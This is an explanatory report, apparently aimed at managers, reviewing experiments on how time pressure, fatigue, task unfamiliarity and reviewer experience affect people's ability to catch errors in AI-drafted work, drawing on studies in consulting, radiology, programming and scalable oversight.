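People without a time limit averaged 30 seconds per review, so the limit allowed enough time for the average review. People with the limit took only about 20 seconds, and Haduong and Smith attribute their drop in performance to rushing. A visible clock may therefore hurt performance even when people have enough time. Raising the stakes did not make people more careful either. When a wrong answer cost them 80 cents, people in two of the three groups became less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice.

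### How long the check takes

The experiments also differed in how easily people could verify the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that automation bias may arise partly because automated output is difficult to verify. In the alien task, people could check the AI's explanation against rules on the same screen. In the hotel task, they had nothing to check the advice against, and people judge only about 55% of these reviews correctly on their own.

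None of these experiments varied both the deadline and the time a check takes, so this explanation remains untested. Suppose an AI-drafted briefing has 30 citations, one of them invented, and the lead needs four minutes to open each source and find the relevant passage. In two hours, the lead can check all 30. In half an hour, the lead can check only seven and has a 23% chance of reaching the invented one. If each check takes one minute, the lead can check all 30 in half an hour, so the shorter deadline makes no difference.

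The harm a deadline does therefore depends on how the time available compares with the time the necessary checks take. A lead can estimate both before starting to read, and ask for a shorter list of claims if there isn't enough time. A deadline also does less harm if the lead wouldn't have opened the sources anyway.

This makes it hard to defend a single figure for the effect of deadlines. A method from safety engineering, explained in a later section, multiplies the chance of human error by up to 11 when time is short, while the largest rise in Swaroop's table is a factor of about 1.4. Most people in these experiments could finish the task within the time limit, but a real deadline may leave no time to check at all.

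### What happens before the draft reaches the reviewer

The analyst is under the same deadline as the lead and usually has more to do. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people in the United States a task that resembles the analyst's. As members of a fictional city council, participants decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused in return for an end to lawsuits. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, which varied in relevance and reliability, and write an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot that had all the documents and was built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

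Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of how trustworthy a document was, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The table shows the average scores, adjusted for participants' attitudes to AI and their confidence.

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
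| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start tended to write better essays when they had ten minutes and worse ones when they had 30. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but some of the individual comparisons were not. With ten minutes, these people clearly did better only than those who got the chatbot at the end, and their lead over people with no chatbot could have been chance. With 30 minutes, their lower scores were a trend that was not statistically significant.

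The evidence of harm is firmer for people's memory of the documents. People who worked for 30 minutes with the chatbot available throughout scored an average of 2.03 out of 7 on summaries written from memory, compared with 2.99 for people who worked without it. They also opened fewer documents while writing (2.42 compared with 3.63). When people worked for ten minutes, the average summary score was about two points in every group, with or without the chatbot.

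Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment can't show whether writers in a hurry pass on more AI errors. But it does show that people can write a reasonable essay without remembering most of its sources. If a chatbot's summary had contained a false statement, many of these writers would have struggled to notice it.

A manager should not treat an analyst's use of AI on a rushed task as a warning sign in itself. If the results carry over to office work, banning AI would not help the analyst know the sources better, and it might make the briefing thinner. Telling the analyst to write first and consult the AI at the end could be worse than a ban. In the ten-minute condition, the people who got the chatbot last scored lowest, and 38% of them said they made little or no use of it.

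The manager should doubt whether the analyst has checked anything. A good draft after a short deadline is little evidence of checking, so the manager should spend the remaining time on the original documents. A long deadline doesn't guarantee that the analyst has read them either. The extra 20 minutes raised essay scores by 3.0 points for people without the chatbot but by only 0.7 for people who had it at the start. The manager will learn more by asking which documents the analyst opened than by asking how long the work took.

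### Workload and fatigue

A reviewer can be short of time without a deadline. Someone who has to approve 40 briefings in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, even if none is urgent. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of specimens rather than a countdown, so their ten-second limit may not reproduce how pathologists behave on a busy day.

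People may also keep working fast after the time pressure ends. Swaroop's first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once people had worked with timers, they kept answering quickly in the blocks without them. That may be why the experiment found no significant rise in how often people followed flawed recommendations when they saw the AI's answer first (51% without timers, 56% with them). If the habit carries over to offices, a team that has just been through a rush may keep reviewing at the same speed. The experiment took only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long the habit would last.

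Fatigue is a separate problem because it can grow no matter how much time the reviewer has for each item. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of short news texts, nearly all written by older AI models. Participants rated how likely each text was to come from a person or a machine, and whether it was legitimate or fake. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to cognitive fatigue.

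The paper reports no significance test for the decline. The median participant stopped after 12 texts, long before 30, and the people who continued may have differed from the rest. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, since 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each, yet the paper gives a minimum of five.

The task was also quite different from checking work. Participants had to judge a text from its style and content, with no source to open, and the researchers had already checked the AI-written texts for factual consistency, so there were no confabulations to find. Participants also became more suspicious as their performance declined, whereas supervisors usually worry that a tired reviewer will approve everything. The visual search experiments suggest that people will instead flag less over time when errors are rare, as in routine work with a strong model.

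Thirty is therefore neither a safe number of briefings to review in one sitting nor a proven limit. A four-page briefing takes far longer to check than a news snippet, so reviewers' attention could lapse much earlier. A team could measure its own limit by planting known errors early and late in a day's queue and comparing how many its reviewers catch at each point.

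## Why are unfamiliar tasks riskier?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if they know what to look for. A team lead with a day to check a briefing on fishing quotas may still approve a false sentence, because it doesn't conflict with anything they know and they don't know which register to check.

A task can be unfamiliar to the AI model, the analyst who uses it, or the reviewer, and often to all three. Each kind of unfamiliarity raises the risk in a different way.

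### New to the AI model, the analyst or the reviewer

An AI model is more likely to make errors on a task unlike anything in its training data. For example, if a team asks it to summarize customs duties from a table with a very unusual layout, it may take figures from the wrong column, and the summary will look as neat as a correct one. The reviewer then has more errors to find, with the same ability to find them as before.

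When a task is new to the analyst, errors are more likely and the first check is weaker. The analyst chooses the documents and words the request. Someone who has never dealt with customs duties may not know that the rate depends on the country of origin, so they leave the country out of the request and then don't notice that the answer assumes one. Anthis and colleagues mention a term for part of this problem, the "gulf of envisioning", which is the difficulty of writing a good request when people are unsure what they want and what the tool can do.

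If a task is new to the reviewer but not to the AI model, the reviewer will catch fewer errors, though the draft will contain no more than usual. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 60% of those. Four flawed drafts in every 100 then get through. If the task is new to the model and the error rate doubles, eight get through. Eight also get through if the task is new to the reviewer and the catch rate falls to 20%. If both happen, 16 get through. A reviewer who knows the subject would restore the catch rate, but the model would still produce just as many flawed drafts.

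The safety-engineering method mentioned earlier multiplies the estimated chance of error by up to 17 when a task is unfamiliar, a figure that a later section examines. Being unfamiliar with a task is different from being new to the job. For example, an analyst with 20 years' experience may never have seen a customs table.

### Uneven ability

A person's success at one task is usually good evidence about similar tasks. An accountant who can prepare the accounts of a large company can almost certainly prepare those of a small one. This inference is much less reliable with AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where AI makes it worse. The paper calls this boundary jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides.

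In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe. In that group, consultants who had GPT-4, then the most capable model available, completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They worked from a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and data. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it. Graders who did not know the right answer scored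 how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Coherence (1 to 10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training materials | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Consultants with AI were faster and more persuasive than those without it, but more of them gave wrong answers. The training materials did not clearly improve accuracy, since the difference between AI users who received them and those who did not was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

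Consultants who used GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations even when their answers were wrong. After adjustment for other differences, their wrong recommendations scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than wrong ones written without AI. They scored around 7 out of 10, while correct recommendations written without AI scored just under 6. The estimated increase is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the answer wrong. Still, a partner choosing between two recommendations by how well they read could easily have picked the wrong one.

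The consultants knew this kind of task well, since the firm uses similar cases in job interviews. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a task is too hard for the AI model, but it can't show the effect of a task being new to the worker, or how often tasks are too hard for the model. In *centaurs and cyborgs*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls that it was hard to find a task on which skilled people would consistently outperform the AI. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may well solve the task used in the experiment.

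AI agents' abilities are still uneven across tasks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate for August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who had watched the agents monitor training runs for a month would have expected far too much of them on the second task.

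Task length was a weaker predictor of completion. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap between the two types of work was 54 points, although the two types may also differ in length.

These rates don't directly measure the share of outputs that were wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the serving-code tasks, but that figure would also include tasks where a researcher stepped in to help. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed over time, so the rise in the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% in March is hard to interpret. If even half of that rise reflects better agents, a supervisor's impression of what AI can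 do goes out of date within months.

The boundary can also fall within a single project. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on old scientific programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the work then shifted to verifying the results. A supervisor impressed by the faster program would still need someone who could tell whether its scientific output was right.

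### How people generalise from what they have seen

Few supervisors have success rates for each type of task, so they generalise from the outputs they happen to have seen. These generalisations may be wrong if supervisors naturally assume that the same tasks are hard for AI and for people. For example, a supervisor who sees a model summarise a contract well may wrongly trust it to count the clauses, or may see it miscount them and wrongly conclude that it can't summarise the contract.

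Anthis and colleagues cite several studies of such inferences. Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found that people thought an AI was less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues similarly found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen an AI's performance on one task often used that information poorly when predicting its performance on a different task.

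In the diagram experiment described earlier, Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people from using the AI tool. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or loop. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. They earned 50 cents if they got to use it and it produced the right diagram, so a higher bid suggests that the person thought success was more likely.

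The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures on easy diagrams had a small but statistically significant effect on how useful people expected AI to be in general. This fits the difference between doubt and reliance described at the start, since people may think less of an AI tool and still use it almost as much.

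The bids also changed little with the number of failures. Someone who expected the tool to keep up its record and cared only about average earnings would bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was six cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who has just watched a model fail half the time may not lower their expectations nearly enough.

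Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can work well with a tool whose abilities are unlike a person's, as long as its limits are clear. People readily rely on a calculator, which can multiply enormous numbers but can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, the limits were fairly easy to learn because anyone can see how complex a diagram is. The researchers propose testing errors that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. Errors in office work are probably more like these. A model might read one supplier's invoices correctly and misread another's because of where the currency symbol appears, and a lead could approve dozens of drafts without noticing the pattern.

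### Reviewers who know less than the AI model

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways that people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise more capable AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. The participants seemed to have learned to cross-examine the model.

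Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, and reached a less encouraging conclusion. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from the simple strategy of answering for oneself when one knew the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise.

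This is an inference from the number of messages, since nobody observed the strategy directly. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people used. The explanation does fit the results for another set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Hardly anyone could have known those answers beforehand, and for these questions the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

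A reviewer who corrects only the answers they already know to be wrong, and accepts the rest, can get a good score with no real checking. Suppose an AI model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the reviewer knows the answers to 40% of them. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the reviewer knows and the ones they don't, the final answers are right 82% of the time (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%). The reviewer has improved on the model and caught 40% of its errors. If the team then moves to a field where the reviewer knows only 5% of the answers, and the model's accuracy stays the same, the score falls to about 72% and the reviewer catches one error in 20. A manager who relied on the catch rate measured on familiar work would badly overestimate the rate on the new work.

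Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which most participants could not know the answers. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also had a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

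Participants with the list got 73% of the answers right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. If they corrected any of its errors, they also rejected about as many of its correct answers.

The research made people more confident in both GPT-4's right and wrong answers, though the increase was smaller for the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look for one. For the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions in its lists were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

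GPT-4 is an old model, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to expert reviewers or to answers that are easier to check. Broader evidence they cite suggests that the reviewer's own ability also matters. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI typically did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

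This is a problem when a task is new to the AI model, because human judgement should be most useful then. A 2021 study by Liu, Lai and Tan looked at examples unlike those in an AI system's training data. On three difficult tasks, people working with the system did no better than the system alone. Reviewers can make up for a model's unfamiliarity with a task only if they know the material themselves, as the consultants without AI did in the brand task.

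### Recognising an unfamiliar task

Supervisors can't usually inspect a model's training data, so they have to recognise an unfamiliar task from the circumstances. One sign is that the team has no earlier work to compare the draft with. If a market was valued at €40 million in last year's briefing and €400 million in this year's draft, the supervisor will ask why. In a first briefing on that market, either figure might go unquestioned. This sign is supported only by reasoning, since none of the experiments in this section varied whether people had an earlier example to look at.

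Another bad sign is that nobody available can check the work. Before opening the draft, the lead can ask who on the team could name a plausible mistake in a briefing on this subject. If nobody can, the lead is in much the same position as the freelancers with their surgery questions. Of the evidence here, Recchia's experiment comes closest to testing this sign, but it had no specialist reviewers, so it can't show how many more errors a specialist would have caught.

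A change in source or format is easier to overlook because the task keeps its old name. A monthly sales report may be routine until a supplier starts sending scanned pages instead of a spreadsheet, or switches from euros to thousands of euros. An update to the AI model can also make a routine task riskier, since the new version may be worse at something the old one did well. Liu, Lai and Tan's study, which measured how accurate people were with AI, supports treating unfamiliar material as a risk. However, none of these experiments tested whether supervisors who watch for format changes catch more errors.

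When only the format has changed, a team can make its own precedent by putting last month's data into the new format, asking the AI model for the report again, and comparing the result with the version people have already checked.

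## Does inexperience make AI errors harder to catch?

Recchia's experiment left open how much knowing a field protects people from wrong AI answers, but medical researchers have compared beginners with experienced practitioners directly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

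| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The inexperienced group was also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that overstated the risk.

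We can't infer from these figures how often radiologists will miss a real system's errors. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images (30%), far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Every image came with a suggestion, so we also don't know how many of those 12 the radiologists would have misclassified on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

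### Later comparisons of beginners and experts

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* avoids the problem of the missing baseline, because its nine readers assessed brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that experience protects against AI errors, though it comes from very few people.

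A much larger study found less protection. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums as normal or as one of two kinds of ear infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probabilities from an invented AI. The probabilities favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs, which are the ones covered in the table.

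| Clinical experience | Participants | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% |

Every group lost 15 to 20 percentage points, and the most experienced physicians lost the most. With wrong advice, they did slightly worse than physicians with five years of experience or less did with no advice.

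Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI misled less experienced people more often. Both results can be true, because the most experienced physicians abandoned a smaller share of their correct diagnoses but had more of them to lose. When the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, participants abandoned 174 of these diagnoses and kept 148. The least experienced physicians abandoned roughly 55% of theirs, and the most experienced roughly 47%. This difference could easily be chance, since the 47% figure is based on fewer than 60 diagnoses of three photographs.

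*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked at three X-ray examinations with help from a real AI system, which had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

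The difference in how often people changed their minds was statistically significant. The difference in lost accuracy is much less certain, because it comes from 53 final decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, which would make anyone less accurate.

The study with the largest difference between experience levels also had the smallest sample. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Software highlighted relevant behaviours in the children's records and suggested a diagnosis for half of the cases. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of four decisions right, while those who had finished training got four of six right (66.7%). These decisions came from two cases, and in one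 of them the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism.

Leroy and colleagues suggest that scepticism led the trained clinicians to make more mistakes when the software was right. In those cases, the trained clinicians made the correct decision nine times out of 16 (56.25%), compared with 11 out of 16 (68.75%) for trainees, but this is a difference of only two decisions.

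The larger studies give no sign that experienced people rejected good advice more often. When the invented AI was right about an eardrum, accuracy rose by 16 points among the most experienced physicians and by 14 among students. Qualified radiographers gained 14.7 points from correct AI feedback, and students gained 13.0. Agarwal's radiologists were too sceptical, but these comparisons don't show that experience generally makes people so.

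The studies suggest that experience reduces the risk by an uncertain amount and never removes it. The best evidence that experience helps comes from false alarms, where the AI reports a problem that isn't there. Much less is known about whether it helps when the AI misses a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time on those cases. These results aren't broken down by experience.

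A senior reviewer is a better safeguard than a junior one, but seniority is a poor reason for a team lead to skip the check. A lawyer who has read 500 supply contracts is more likely than a trainee to notice that an AI-drafted summary gives the wrong notice period. The lawyer may still accept the error if they read the summary first.

### Experience with the subject and experience with AI

None of these comparisons was about experience with AI. Someone can have 20 years in customs law and only a week with an AI model, or be new to customs law but used to working with AI. The two kinds of experience may have opposite effects. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammography, recorded participants' experience of classifying mammograms separately from their experience of using AI tools. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues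 had had bad experiences with earlier detection software, which could make them distrust any AI.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) concludes from a study of professional practice that AI-assisted software development is a trainable skill which "seniority does not reliably supply". A manager therefore can't assume that the most senior engineer on a team is the best at reviewing AI-written code.

Experience with AI doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on lung cancer diagnosis with medical students who were new to reading scans. Among the 336 participants in the first, previous experience with AI made practically no difference to how many of 30 scans they diagnosed correctly (an estimated 0.07 fewer, with a standard error of 0.26). The students had little knowledge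 of the subject to combine with their experience of AI, so the result may not hold for specialists. But ChatGPT's errors misled some of the AI-trained doctors in the earlier trial, even though they knew their subject.

The available evidence weakly suggests that people who use AI often check it less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite two surveys of knowledge workers. In one, frequent AI use was associated with weaker critical thinking and with leaving more of the mental work to the tool. In the other, workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI.

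As Shen and Tamkin point out, such surveys can't show that AI use caused the difference. People who dislike checking may be more attracted to AI. Critical thinking also isn't the same as checking. A frequent user may have learned that a model's summaries are usually sound but its citations aren't, and so open every source and skim the rest. That user would check less than a cautious beginner but might catch more errors. To settle the question, researchers would have to record what frequent and occasional users open, and plant errors for them to find.

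### How AI can hide inexperience

The evidence so far concerns inexperienced people who review AI output. Supervisors face a related problem when an inexperienced person wrote the draft. Before AI, a junior analyst's inexperience often showed in the briefing. The structure wandered, a technical term was slightly off, or a paragraph stopped just where the difficult part began. A supervisor who noticed these faults knew to read more closely or sit down with the analyst. An AI model can remove them all without improving the analyst's knowledge.

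A programming study offers direct evidence of part of this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They compared an AI agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students first took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Afterwards, they answered questions about the code they had submitted, such as what a particular piece did and how the page would behave if someone changed it.

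Higher quiz scores predicted better websites among students who used the chatbot, but not among those who used the agent, because nearly all of the agent group's websites scored highly. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their own code better. On average, students who used the agent understood their code much less well than those who used the chatbot. Someone who saw only the agent group's finished websites could not have told the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

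The "experts" in this study were students with good quiz scores, and a harder task might have separated them from the novices again. Balepur and colleagues scored the websites against a list of requirements and did not ask experienced programmers to guess who wrote each one. A senior engineer might notice clues in the code that the list missed.

The claim that AI hides inexperience in written work is an inference. Shen and Tamkin note that in studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain most from AI. If beginners improve more than experts, the two groups' finished work becomes more alike. But when Kenyan small business owners received advice from GPT-4, the strongest performers improved and the weaker ones did worse. None of these studies tested whether managers reading AI-assisted reports could tell which authors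 were junior.

In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, one respondent thought the English in papers was improving but "we don't know what we're writing anymore". *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that senior engineers can fail to notice that AI is taking over the work that juniors used to learn from, and that organisations therefore have a greater duty to act.

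A lead who can no longer tell from a draft how much its author knows has to find out another way. In Balepur's study, questions about the code revealed differences that were not visible in the websites. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online platform for programming contests. Yao reaches a similar view, that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired. The patterns in the records are consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude people who use it to replace practice. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between the groups could explain the patterns.

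A lead can ask the analyst why the briefing uses one market estimate and not another. This takes two minutes, and the answer will often show whether the analyst chose the estimate or just accepted the one the AI supplied. It also helps to know who drafted each section, because the lead can no longer tell from the text.

### Why juniors' advice about AI can mislead seniors

Managers who feel they don't understand AI well enough often turn to their youngest staff, who seem to know the tools best. Kellogg, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and colleagues examined whether that is wise. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants who had just used GPT-4 to solve a business problem in an experiment. The consultants had one to two years' experience in their jobs and little with this technology, according to MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling*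 (2024). The interviewers asked them what difficulties AI might create in their work with managers and how to deal with those difficulties.

The juniors reasonably expected managers to worry about whether the output was accurate, explainable and relevant. But Kellogg and colleagues judged the juniors' solutions weak after comparing them with what AI experts recommended. They found that the juniors didn't understand the technology deeply, relied on changing people's habits when the system itself needed changing, and thought only about their own project when the whole firm or the AI's developer had to act.

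MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* gives two examples of how juniors and experts differ on handling inaccurate AI output. Juniors suggested using AI to add to material that people had written, not to create it from scratch. Experts would have leaders decide first which tasks can tolerate errors. Juniors also wanted to train people to validate results, while experts would rather choose a model that links to its sources.

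The juniors' advice could mislead a senior because it sounds practical but doesn't address the hardest decision, which is whether to use AI for a task at all. For example, a manager might adopt the seemingly cautious rule that the team always writes the first draft and the AI only improves it. The team could follow that rule without asking whether they should use the model for a client's tax briefing. The AI could still insert an invented reference while polishing the text, as it did to Topaz.

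Some of the criticism of juniors now looks weaker than the general warning. The paper, as quoted by VentureBeat, made its comparison with what experts recommended "at the time", which was 2023. Links to sources haven't replaced the need to train people to validate results, since many people, like most of those in Kim's quiz experiment, never open them. The juniors also suggested that managers review prompts as well as responses, which is a good way to find a false premise in a request. The study can't show that senior consultants would have given better answers, because Kellogg and colleagues interviewed only juniors.

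Supervisors have reason not to treat skill with an AI tool as knowledge of its risks. A junior employee who writes excellent prompts can teach a senior colleague to do the same, but may be no better at predicting when the output will be wrong.

### Does working with AI build the skill to check it?

Inexperience would matter less if it passed quickly. People who learn a job with AI seem more likely to learn to spot its errors when they do more of the thinking themselves.

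Shen and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic with 52 software developers, most of whom had at least four years' coding experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python programming tools that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code.

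The AI group was not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on the quiz. Engineer's Codex reports that the gap was largest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86%, and those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. People who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, and those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors took the longest and averaged 24%. The 26 developers were spread over six patterns of use, so each average comes from a handful of people. They also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. In Balepur's results,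 students who automatically accepted the agent's edits also tended to understand their code less well.

In experiments with medical students, He and colleagues found the opposite: using AI improved later work without it. In the second experiment, 240 students diagnosed 30 scans, the last 15 without AI. Those who had seen the AI's assessments of the first 15 got 88% of the last 15 right, compared with 78% for students who never had AI. A third group, which had seen the AI's probabilities only during a short training workshop, got 82% right.

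The coding assistant could deliver a finished answer, which a developer could paste in without reading. The medical system outlined a growth on the scan and estimated the probability of cancer, but the student still had to look at the scan and decide. Because the system was right about 83% of the time, its estimates also gave students fairly reliable feedback as they learned what cancer looks like. Most office use of AI resembles using the coding assistant.

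The first lung cancer experiment also measured how well novices distinguished the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. All the students in this comparison had AI while diagnosing the scans, but only half had also trained with it. The table shows how often their diagnoses differed from its predictions.

| Training | Departed from right predictions | Departed from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
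| Without AI | 23% | 67% |
| With AI | 16% | 65% |

Students who had trained with AI accepted more of its correct predictions than other students did, but hardly any more of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their *d′* was about 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the others. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that learning with AI can improve people's judgement of its output. However, the gain is small, and only five of the 30 predictions were wrong. He and colleagues also counted a prediction as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 50%, so some of the "errors" may have been estimates such as 55%, which wouldn't have been very persuasive.

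In the first experiment, students who had trained with AI then worked without it. Their overall accuracy rose from 68% to 71% because they raised fewer false alarms, but they seemed to miss slightly more cancers. Combining their judgments wouldn't have helped much. When the researchers simulated panels of three of these students, the majority was right 73% of the time, compared with 80% if the students' errors had been independent. If a team's juniors all learned the work in the same way, their agreement on an AI-drafted briefing is weaker evidence that the briefing is right than it looks.

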